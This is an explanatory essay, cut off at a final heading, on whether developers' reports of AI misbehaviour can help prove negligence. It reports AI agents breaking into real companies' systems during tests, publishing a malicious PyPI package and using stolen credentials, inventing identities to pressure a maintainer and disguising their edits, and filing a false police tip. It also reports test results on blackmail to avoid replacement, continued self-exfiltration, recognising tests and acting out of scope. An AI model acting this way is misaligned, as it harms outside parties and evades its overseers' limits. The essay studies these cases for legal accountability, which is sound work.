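# Developers' Reports of AI Misbehaviour and Legal Responsibility

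## What developers report and what negligence law asks

Companies that build advanced AI models publish accounts of those models misbehaving by deceiving people, exceeding their instructions, or breaking into other people's computer systems. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. It added that precautions by Anthropic and its testing contractor "could have prevented these incidents, or at least reduced their likelihood". Does such an account help to prove that the developer was at fault?

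An agent is an AI model connected to software tools so that it can carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Developers train and test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the internet and other systems. In Anthropic's tests, a misunderstanding between the company and its contractor left the test machines with live internet access, although the prompt stated that they had none. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that broke out of its sandbox. Its instructions were to post some results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but over about an hour it found a vulnerability in the sandbox and also posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. A court weighing fault would probably care about the difference between these failures, because a check of the connections might have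 caught the first, while an unknown vulnerability is harder to guard against.

Both events are incidents, meaning that a model acted outside its authorised limits on a real system, whether or not damage followed. In the GitHub case, the main consequence OpenAI described was that other entrants in a public contest used the model's method. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, known misbehaviour and safeguards.

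### Four kinds of report

Developers usually publish the results of constructed tests in system cards. These tests are scenarios designed to find out whether a model will misbehave, usually with simulated people and systems. OpenAI based some of its tests on real failures. After the GitHub posting and similar events, it paused internal use of the model, built new monitoring, and replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had gone wrong. OpenAI reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were of low severity, but it gave no counts and judged the severity itself. Results like these can show that a developer knew its model was capable of a certain kind of behaviour, but they cannot show that anyone was injured, because the tests harm nobody outside the simulation.

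Incidents that a developer finds in its own records are closer to what a plaintiff needs. Anthropic began its review on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It searched 141,006 test runs and found six, making up three incidents, in which a model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. By the time it published, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Without the report, they might never have learned that they had a possible claim, or against whom. But the developer decides what to search for and how to describe what it finds. Anthropic judged the events closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's training, a conclusion in which it has an interest, and it was still discussing an independent review when it published.

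Sometimes several parties reconstruct the same event. OpenAI brought in outside advisers on the Hugging Face breach, including the security firm CrowdStrike, as OpenAI (2026) noted in an update to its first disclosure. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had requested that analysis and limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July. This limit matters for questions of fault because it excludes warning signs that appeared weeks before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had admitted in its own report to missing, or failing to act on, several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test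 environments. OpenAI is therefore the main public source on the point most damaging to it.

Finally, the law requires some reports, which gives developers less freedom to stay silent. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) obliges large developers to publish certain safety information and to notify the state of a "critical safety incident", a category that includes some losses of control over a model. The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours in urgent cases, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' summary, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. CalMatters (2025) reported that nobody can obtain the incident reports through a public records request, and that even the copies shared with legislators and the governor may have trade secrets blacked out. An organisation that suspects an agent broke into its systems therefore cannot use such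 a request to get the developer's report. The state is to begin publishing a summary of the reports in 2027.

The categories partly overlap. For example, SB 53 requires developers to publish some material that they would otherwise put in a system card voluntarily, and a company may report an incident to the state and then describe it on its website.

### The elements of negligence

A person or company is liable for negligence when it owes someone reasonable care, fails to take it, and so causes them harm. Lawyers usually divide negligence into duty, breach, causation and damage. The facts of *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), a California Supreme Court case about a road accident, illustrate all four.

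A truck driver for the supermarket chain Ralphs pulled over beside a freeway to have a snack, where a sign read "Emergency Parking Only". Adelelmo Cabral, driving home from work, veered off the road at high speed, hit the back of the parked trailer and died. His widow sued. To win, she had to establish a duty, meaning that drivers who stop beside a freeway owe other motorists some care, and a breach, meaning that stopping there for a snack was careless in the circumstances. She also had to show that the parked truck was a cause of the death and that the death led to losses a court could value in money. The jury found both men negligent and assigned 90 percent of the fault to Cabral and 10 percent to the truck driver. The widow's net award was $475,298.

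*CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), the Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, requires a plaintiff to prove that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The instruction omits duty because the judge decides whether the defendant owed one.

Duty of care may be the easier part of a negligence case against an AI developer. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argued that the general duty to take reasonable care already covers AI developers, and that a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. One of their hypothetical cases resembles the events of 2026. Researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment through a weakness in the company's containment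 and damages machines around the world. The three thought it plausible that the developer would be liable under existing law.

The most obvious use of a sentence like Anthropic's is to help prove breach. The company wrote that it might have helped to check every route to the internet before the tests began, watch the logs in real time, and read the transcripts more thoroughly. A plaintiff could use this as a ready-made list of omitted precautions. But leaving out a precaution is not careless merely because it would have worked. The truck driver could have prevented the collision by eating his snack somewhere else, and the jury still had to decide whether stopping where he did was unreasonable. Anthropic wrote its list in July, after it knew what had gone wrong. The earliest of its incidents dates from April, and a jury would have to decide what a reasonable developer would have done then.

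The damage requirement can also be an obstacle to a negligence claim. The California instruction cites a 2019 decision about a gas leak, in which the state's Supreme Court held that the gas company had no duty to guard against "purely economic losses", meaning financial losses that do not arise from injury to a person or to property. That rule might prevent a company from recovering the money it spent investigating a break-in and replacing its passwords. The outcome would depend largely on whether the court treated copied or altered data as injury to property. A developer's report can describe in detail what an agent did without addressing damage.

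Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated harm of that general kind. In California, the judge weighs foreseeability in deciding whether a duty exists, and the jury may weigh it in deciding what care was reasonable and which consequences the defendant must answer for. In deciding duty, the judge looks at a whole category of conduct. In *Cabral*, it was enough that vehicles do leave freeways and hit things beside them, and the truck's distance of 16 feet from the traffic was a detail for the jury. For AI, the judge might ask whether testing agents that can hack is the sort of activity that injures outsiders if it goes wrong, while the jury would consider what the particular developer knew when it ran the test.

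The date of a report therefore matters as much as its content. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a client note from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, says that two disclosures in nine days do not amount to an industry pattern but do mean that the risk is "no longer hypothetical". That is a fair reading for any developer running such tests from August 2026 onward. It gives much weaker support to a claim against Anthropic over April, when neither disclosure existed. A plaintiff would have to find the warning elsewhere, perhaps in the results of earlier constructed tests.

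### Who can be sued

An AI model cannot be a defendant because it is not a legal person. Courts hear claims against human beings and against organisations, such as companies, that can own property and owe debts. A model also has no money to pay damages. "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company," said the former Federal Trade Commission official Aaron Rieke, quoted by Keith (2026) in *Panel*, a report on a discussion in Washington that October.

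The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system alleged to have caused harm from arguing as a defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still present other defences, including evidence that their conduct did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that some other person or company shares the blame.

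Most disputes over an agent's conduct will probably be about that last point, because several companies usually contribute to what an agent does. The developer is the most obvious target, according to experts whose views The Indian Express summarised in August 2026. A testing contractor may be another. Irregular ran the test environments in which all three of Anthropic's incidents began. Meta said that a misconfiguration by the same firm had accidentally given one of Meta's models internet access during testing, after which the model hacked another company. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote publicly that it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That statement describes its engineering practice and is not a concession of full legal liability.

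Once an agent is in use outside the laboratory, more parties may be liable for the harm it causes. A business that deploys an agent, for example to handle its purchasing, decides what the agent can access and who monitors it. A user who tells an agent to break into a bank account is also an obvious defendant, but may be unable to pay damages. It is less certain that the developer would share liability for such a user's act, because California law generally imposes no duty to protect people from a third party's conduct unless a special relationship exists. The company whose systems an agent entered may also face claims from customers for failing to protect their data. A jury can divide fault among these parties by percentage, as the jury did between the two drivers in *Cabral*, and the defendants can bring claims against one another.

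### Allegations, findings and precedents

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable" and states that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state has yet to prove these allegations, including the claim that OpenAI made this admission. Its lawyers plead them "based on information and belief", which means that the plaintiff believes them to be true but may not have first-hand knowledge of them.

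KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit seems to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has dealt constructively with the Attorney General's office. The reply may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it may also hurt the company's defence, because a challenge that every laboratory has identified is hard to call unforeseeable. California sued for unfair competition and public nuisance rather than negligence, so the court may never have to consider the four elements in the form set out above.

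A finding is a decision about the facts that a judge or jury reaches after hearing evidence, and it settles the matter between the parties to that case. The jury's conclusion that the Ralphs driver was 10 percent at fault is a finding, so another jury need not reach the same conclusion about another truck. A precedent is a ruling on a point of law that courts must follow in later cases. In *Cabral*, an appeal court threw out the widow's award on the ground that Ralphs owed her husband no duty. The California Supreme Court disagreed, and its ruling that drivers owe ordinary care when they stop beside a freeway is a precedent that binds the state's lower courts. The court expressly did not decide whether this driver had been careless, because Ralphs had not contested the point.

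A developer's report is evidence that a plaintiff can quote in an allegation and a jury might rely on for a finding. Precedent will take longer to develop. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on the liability of companies that develop general-purpose models. They gave reasons to expect it to build up slowly: the great majority of viable injury claims settle before judgment, and the rest can take years, sometimes decades. Some claims are never brought, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said that he has no plans to sue OpenAI.

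## Misbehaviour found in tests built to look for it

A plaintiff who needs to show that a developer had an early warning would probably start with a test from May 2025, described in Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace the model and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing the model's values, the model threatened in 84 percent of runs to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so more often when the emails implied that the values differed.

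Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. The company reported that the model otherwise strongly preferred ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Earlier Claude models had also blackmailed the engineer, though less often, so by May 2025 Anthropic knew of the behaviour in more than one model.

Another finding in the same system card may be more useful to a plaintiff. When a scenario made it appear to the model that it had already begun copying itself off Anthropic's servers without permission, it generally continued. Anthropic wrote that its ordinary training had not substantially penalised this, that it had added targeted fixes only very late, and that the behaviour was "still largely present in the final model". The company released the model because it reasoned that its security would stop such an attempt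 and that its models generally avoid starting one. The card therefore records that Anthropic knew about the behaviour and why it accepted the risk, and a court could examine whether those reasons were good.

Anthropic had also hired Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, to examine an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that this version deceived people so often when deception helped it reach a goal that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside the company. Anthropic attributed most of the problem to the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions, which Anthropic had not yet corrected. It pointed out that most of Apollo's scenarios told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and that fictional company names left the real level of risk uncertain. But Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests for the version it released, and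 relied on similar scenarios of its own to conclude that this version behaved roughly like other models already on the market. A plaintiff could reasonably ask why nobody repeated Apollo's tests on the released version.

Anthropic later published a larger study, *Agentic Misalignment*, covering 16 models. In a blog post of the same name, the software developer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic emphasised the problem was not unique to its own models. That makes it harder for the other developers to claim that they had never heard of the problem.

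### The objection that the scenarios are contrived

Few companies would give an assistant emails containing both the plan to replace it and evidence of an engineer's affair, and then leave it no honest way to object. In the Claude Opus 4 system card, Anthropic acknowledged that another test scenario was "stretching the limits of plausibility". In that scenario, the model found evidence that it would be retrained for a mercenary group and made an unauthorised copy of itself.

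The objection is sound if someone uses the 84 percent as an estimate of how often Claude blackmails people. The figure is the rate of blackmail in a situation Anthropic had arranged. A rate for ordinary use would also depend on how often a real assistant ends up in a similar situation, which the test did not measure. Anthropic reported that the behaviour was hard to elicit and did not seem to affect the model in more ordinary circumstances.

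Developers reply that they run these tests for another purpose. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, VentureBeat quoted Anthropic as saying it wanted to find the most concerning actions a model might attempt if given the opportunity, not how likely that opportunity was. OpenAI likewise described the test environment as intentionally difficult. Fortune (2025) made a similar point about the blackmail test, which, contrived or not, showed that the model was capable of unethical strategic reasoning when it had a survival-like objective and no ethical options.

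This reply seems right but incomplete. One run in which an assistant threatens an engineer is enough to show that this can happen, and publication shows that the developer knew by that date. Whether that knowledge made a particular later harm foreseeable is a separate legal question, and the answer may depend on how closely the harm resembles the test.

### Newer tests and a cancelled release

By 2026 developers were publishing many more tests of this kind, usually with an older model for comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the new model with the previous one, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives the main rates of misbehaviour. In the planted-target test, OpenAI placed a vulnerable system, called a honeypot, near a hacking exercise to see whether the model would attack it instead of doing the assigned task.

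| Test | What counted as misbehaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked command | Retrying or getting round a command that an automated safety reviewer had refused | 5% | 0% |
| Workplace barrier | Looking for another way past an access error or a policy notice | 64% | 19% |
| Planted target | Mounting a substantial attack on a system outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Message board | Following planted instructions to act improperly, such as disclosing private information | 52% | 0% |
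| Office work, without confirmation rules | Any unintended outcome, such as a data leak or an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Office work, with confirmation rules | As above | 8.0% | 3.0% |

OpenAI ran the first three tests without the additional safeguards around its released products, and it chose the hardest hacking problems for the planted-target test. The Sol figures are therefore high partly because OpenAI designed the tests to find misbehaviour. The planted-target test involved only two services in one unusual kind of exercise, and OpenAI wrote that a result of zero did not establish that Astra would respect every limit in real settings.

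To get closer to ordinary use, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had Astra and Sol each generate that turn again, while another model simulated the responses of the software tools. An automated monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user had asked Astra for help with duplicate notifications, and it used a service's secret credential to read workplace messages without asking for authorisation. Although Astra received fewer flags overall, it received more than Sol for searching for credentials.

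Astra's total is about one flag in every 1,600 tasks, the closest figure in the system card to a rate of serious misbehaviour in use. It is limited as evidence because the tasks came from OpenAI's staff, whose work may not resemble that of its customers, and OpenAI itself treated the result mainly as a signal about risk inside the company. The figure also depends on what OpenAI's own monitor classed as misbehaviour. To check realism, OpenAI had a model compare the simulated sessions with the originals and pick which was real. The model picked Astra's simulated version 42.6 percent of the time, fairly close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

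Based on such results, OpenAI described Astra as better aligned than Sol, meaning that it acted more reliably as OpenAI intended. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it had shelved the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, and that in some tests the new model did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users about its work.

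Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which relied on a Wall Street Journal interview with Jain, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing tasks. But it also continued without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools or services when doing so could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not identify.

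Outsiders cannot tell how large the deterioration was without names or rates for those evaluations. The decision still shows that OpenAI had a standard for release and was willing to miss a launch date over it. A plaintiff harmed by one of OpenAI's other models might therefore ask for that model's results on the same evaluations.

### Models that recognise a test

The results above are harder to interpret if the model can tell it is being tested. Anthropic had already called this a major risk in the Claude Opus 4 card, because a model that recognises a scenario as fictional may act differently in the real situation. Apollo and OpenAI jointly examined this problem in a September 2025 study of covert actions, which are actions a model hides from the people it works for.

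Researchers usually check a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts, for signs that it recognises a test. In the simulated Codex tasks, OpenAI found remarks suggesting such recognition in 9.6 percent of Astra's sessions and 2.8 percent of Sol's. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had made such a remark, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This counts against the suspicion that Astra did better only because it recognised the simulation.

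It does not remove the suspicion, though, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. OpenAI also reported that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. In September 2026 the newsletter Transformer raised the concern that Astra might be pretending to be well behaved to pass OpenAI's tests. Nobody has shown that Astra was pretending, but counts of written remarks cannot rule it out.

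Apollo drew a firmer conclusion from its own work on Astra, which OpenAI included in the card. It advised that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction, because it had only three days for testing and, at the highest reasoning setting, found remarks about being evaluated in 50.6 percent of Astra's samples. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. A developer that cited these figures in court as proof of care would have to address Apollo's own refusal to rely on them.

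Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. OpenAI acknowledged that a model may act recklessly because it takes its surroundings for a toy environment in which nothing matters. A high rate of misbehaviour would then overstate the danger.

### Simulated attacks in the UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release. In July 2026 it reported that every model it had tested on hacking tasks at least sometimes tried to cheat by taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 percent of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

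AISI then built a more specific test for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. The test was based on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source software projects. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. GPT-6 Astra had no access to a real network, and other models simulated everything it encountered.

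Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports AISI's finding, published on 28 September, that the pre-release version of Astra completed an attack on targets outside the exercise in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, although AISI had run fewer tests on GPT-5.5. Astra also created fake identities to deceive the simulated developers, and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this sort of activity.

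Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. This behaviour is a warning to developers about unclear instructions as well as about the model.

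Astra misbehaved less often when its instructions were clearer. OpenAI's system card, published 25 days earlier, contains figures from what appears to be an earlier round of the same test. Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12 percent rate is well below the 29.2 percent that AISI later published. A lawyer who cites either rate should expect opposing counsel to cite the other.

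There is a bigger discrepancy between these results and those of OpenAI's planted-target test. Both tests measured whether a model stuck on a hard hacking problem would attack something outside the problem. In OpenAI's test, Sol attacked in more than half of the runs and Astra in none, but in AISI's test, Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol. Which model looks safer therefore depends on the test, which is a good reason to treat each rate as a description of a model in a particular setting. A general claim such as "better aligned" likewise depends heavily on which tests the developer has in mind.

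AISI described simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results. Astra frequently mentioned in its reasoning that the environment might not be real. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the test would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. But models can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one, which was a risk in the misconfigured tests behind Anthropic's break-ins. Such a mistaken belief would not have protected the affected organisations.

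### A test that became an incident

AISI had seen this happen in its own laboratory two months before it published the simulations. Its *Incident Report* describes an exercise in July 2026 in which AISI ran seven models 122 times on two simulated company networks. To measure hacking ability, AISI gave the agents access to the live internet and switched off the developers' classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

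In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the contribution, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent either to deceive people or to avoid deceiving them.

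These figures imply that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21 percent, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often it generally misbehaves. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. It left behind accounts and other material that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the exercise harder than AISI intended by giving the agent the impression that it could not complete the task without going out of scope. The faulty prompt does not fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in runs with adequate instructions. AISI said that it could not yet tell how likely such behaviour was under other conditions or when the agent understood that its actions were real.

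The objection that test scenarios are contrived came up here too. Willison wrote that attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" to him, given open internet access and no classifiers. The incident is therefore weaker evidence about commercial products, since developers do not sell the models in that configuration. But this argument does not help a tester or developer that uses the configuration in its own laboratory, because if an outside observer found the outcome unsurprising, the people who chose the configuration should have been able to predict it.

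AISI largely accepted this criticism. It said it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI has since begun building finer controls on internet access and monitoring that can block an action during a run.

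Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* praised the thoroughness of AISI's 35-page technical report, but questioned why AISI was running such a test without better controls four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. On 4 August, the day AISI made the incident public, a second testing organisation reported more cases in which Anthropic and OpenAI models had tried to compromise outside systems, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

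## Incidents that reached outside systems

The AISI exercise was one of more than a dozen incidents made public in 2026 in which models acted on real systems outside the laboratory. The table lists the main ones in order of publication, apart from the Hugging Face breach. A dash marks a missing detail.

| Incident | Date of event | Who found it | Notice to affected party | Publication | Known effect |
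|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: sandbox exercise with an early Claude Mythos Preview | — | — | — | April | Model posted details of its breakout on public websites |
| OpenAI: results posted to GitHub | — | — | — | 20 July | Other contest entrants used the model's method |
| Anthropic: three break-ins during security tests | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | 27 July, to the two organisations it could reach | 30 July | Models took credentials and user data, deleted records and spread malicious code to 15 systems |
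| AISI: tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models | From 25 July | AISI, 28 July | — | 4 August | AISI found no resulting harm |
| Meta: break-in during a security test | — | — | — | 5 August | Model hacked one company |
| Anthropic: fourth break-in | January | Anthropic, August | — | By 10 September | Model gained administrator access, altered settings and read personal information |
| Google | May | — | — | September, after press reports | — |
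| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | — | 10 September | By 23 September | Agent gained unauthorised access |
| OpenAI: training run | 20 September | OpenAI | — | By 25 September | Agent queried an outside chatbot |
| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic, 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Tip went to spam |
| Anthropic: US visa forms | May and August | Anthropic, late September | By 9 October | 9 October | Model filed 20 incomplete applications, none processed |
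| Anthropic: Georgia voter statistics | — | Anthropic | Weeks before publication | 25 October | Model retrieved aggregate counts |

### The delays

The broadcaster CNA reported in November 2026 that AI companies had often disclosed such incidents weeks or months after they occurred, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. The false police tip has the most complete timeline. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that the model submitted the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the submission.

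The Philadelphia Police Department called the delay "unacceptable" without distinguishing the 72 days Anthropic took to detect the tip from the nine days it then took to report it. A lawyer would want to distinguish them, because the first period suggests that Anthropic did not watch its tests closely enough, and the second that it was slow to pass on what it had found.

Almost all of the delay in reporting the three break-ins disclosed in July came before they were discovered. The earliest happened in April and went unnoticed for 85 to 114 days, but Anthropic sent notices three days after identifying it. The January break-in went unnoticed for at least six months. OpenAI's Medicare case is harder to judge. The Australian government learned of it 84 days after the event, and how much of that delay counts against OpenAI depends on when the company first knew.

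OpenAI made its 20 September incident public much more quickly, within five days. An agent in a training run had got past a filter meant to restrict its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

Notifying a victim late can add to the harm, because an organisation cannot replace stolen passwords until it knows about the theft. Late publication matters less to the victim, and the developer does not always control the timing. *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (Ghaffary) says that Anthropic's report of 9 October named none of the outside organisations, at the request of some of them. In the Georgia case, *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, 2026) reported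 that Anthropic had told the state and the White House weeks earlier. The article's source said that federal officials had urged Georgia to make the incident public sooner and that the state had not done so.

### What Anthropic's search found

Much of this record exists because Anthropic searched its own past tests. In July it used AI agents to look for runs in which Claude had reached the internet from a supposedly sealed environment. In August, while assembling transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that the first search had missed, including the January break-in. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This second search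 found the same four break-ins and no others that Anthropic considered as severe.

All four incidents began with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In one exercise, the fictional target company shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It extracted credentials and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Anthropic's September assessment added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, neither of which appeared in the July account. The deletion could matter in a negligence suit, because a court may more readily treat data as damaged property if it was destroyed than if it was copied.

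Claude Mythos 5 carried out the most elaborate attack. It found that the fictional company's setup instructions told employees to install a software package that did not exist, so it wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to buy a phone number with payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one, but both attempts failed. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

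The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a scanner belonging to a security company that routinely checks new packages for malicious code. The package sent that company's credentials back to Mythos 5, which used them to get into one of the company's databases. Mythos 5 had no information about the company when it uploaded the package. A plaintiff in that position would have to argue that harm to whoever installed the package was foreseeable, even though nobody could have identified the victim in advance.

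In the third case, an internal research model could not reach its simulated target, scanned roughly 9,000 others on the internet and broke into one company's application with well-known techniques. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real. OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026), a summary of a SecurityWeek article, reports that the model in the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, tried to abandon the exercise once it realised it could not reach the target. Anthropic wrote that the model was unable to abort the task and then broke into outside systems.

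### Human error and model behaviour

Anthropic believes that none of the four break-ins would have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. The same contractor, Irregular, built all four environments. Anthropic also contributed by telling the models in its instructions that they had no internet access and never stating which systems were in scope. Based on this evidence, Anthropic argued in July that its models had attacked real companies because they believed the companies were part of the exercise.

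By September Anthropic had partly withdrawn that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It reran the models from various points in the original transcripts, changing the evidence they saw to test whether they acted differently. When Mythos 5 had clearer evidence that it was on the real internet, it acknowledged possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was more responsive, and went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it.

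The reruns also weakened a reassuring part of the July account, in which Anthropic had reported that its most recent model stopped on its own after recognising a real target. In most of the reruns, that model continued attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, meaning that they read the evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness, meaning that they kept trying to finish the task even when this could do harm. When Anthropic recreated part of the PyPI scenario in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved this way about 30 percent of the time, and only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

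This revision matters to anyone using a developer's report as evidence. The July post, written a week after the search began, supports a defence that a contractor's mistake misled well-behaved models. The September assessment supports a further argument, that Anthropic ran models with dangerous tendencies in an environment nobody had properly checked. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had described milder forms of both faults in earlier system cards. It could respond that its pre-release checks had given no warning of anything this severe.

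Human and model failures combine differently in the other incidents. Meta likewise blamed Irregular, which did not immediately respond to a request for comment, The Indian Express reported. AISI, by contrast, had opened the connection on purpose, a difference that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) emphasises. In the visa incident, a practice page either failed to load or was closed by the model, according to Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026). Even if a technical fault kept the page from loading, the model decided to look for a real one. It then went to the State Department's live website and filed its applications there.

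The Philadelphia tip came from a test in which Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic said it had forbidden the model to log in, enter personal data or submit "anything destructive", but had not ruled out submitting forms. That is a serious gap in the instructions for a test on live websites, but it doesn't explain why the model claimed to have seen someone near the scene of a murder.

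### Kinds of conduct

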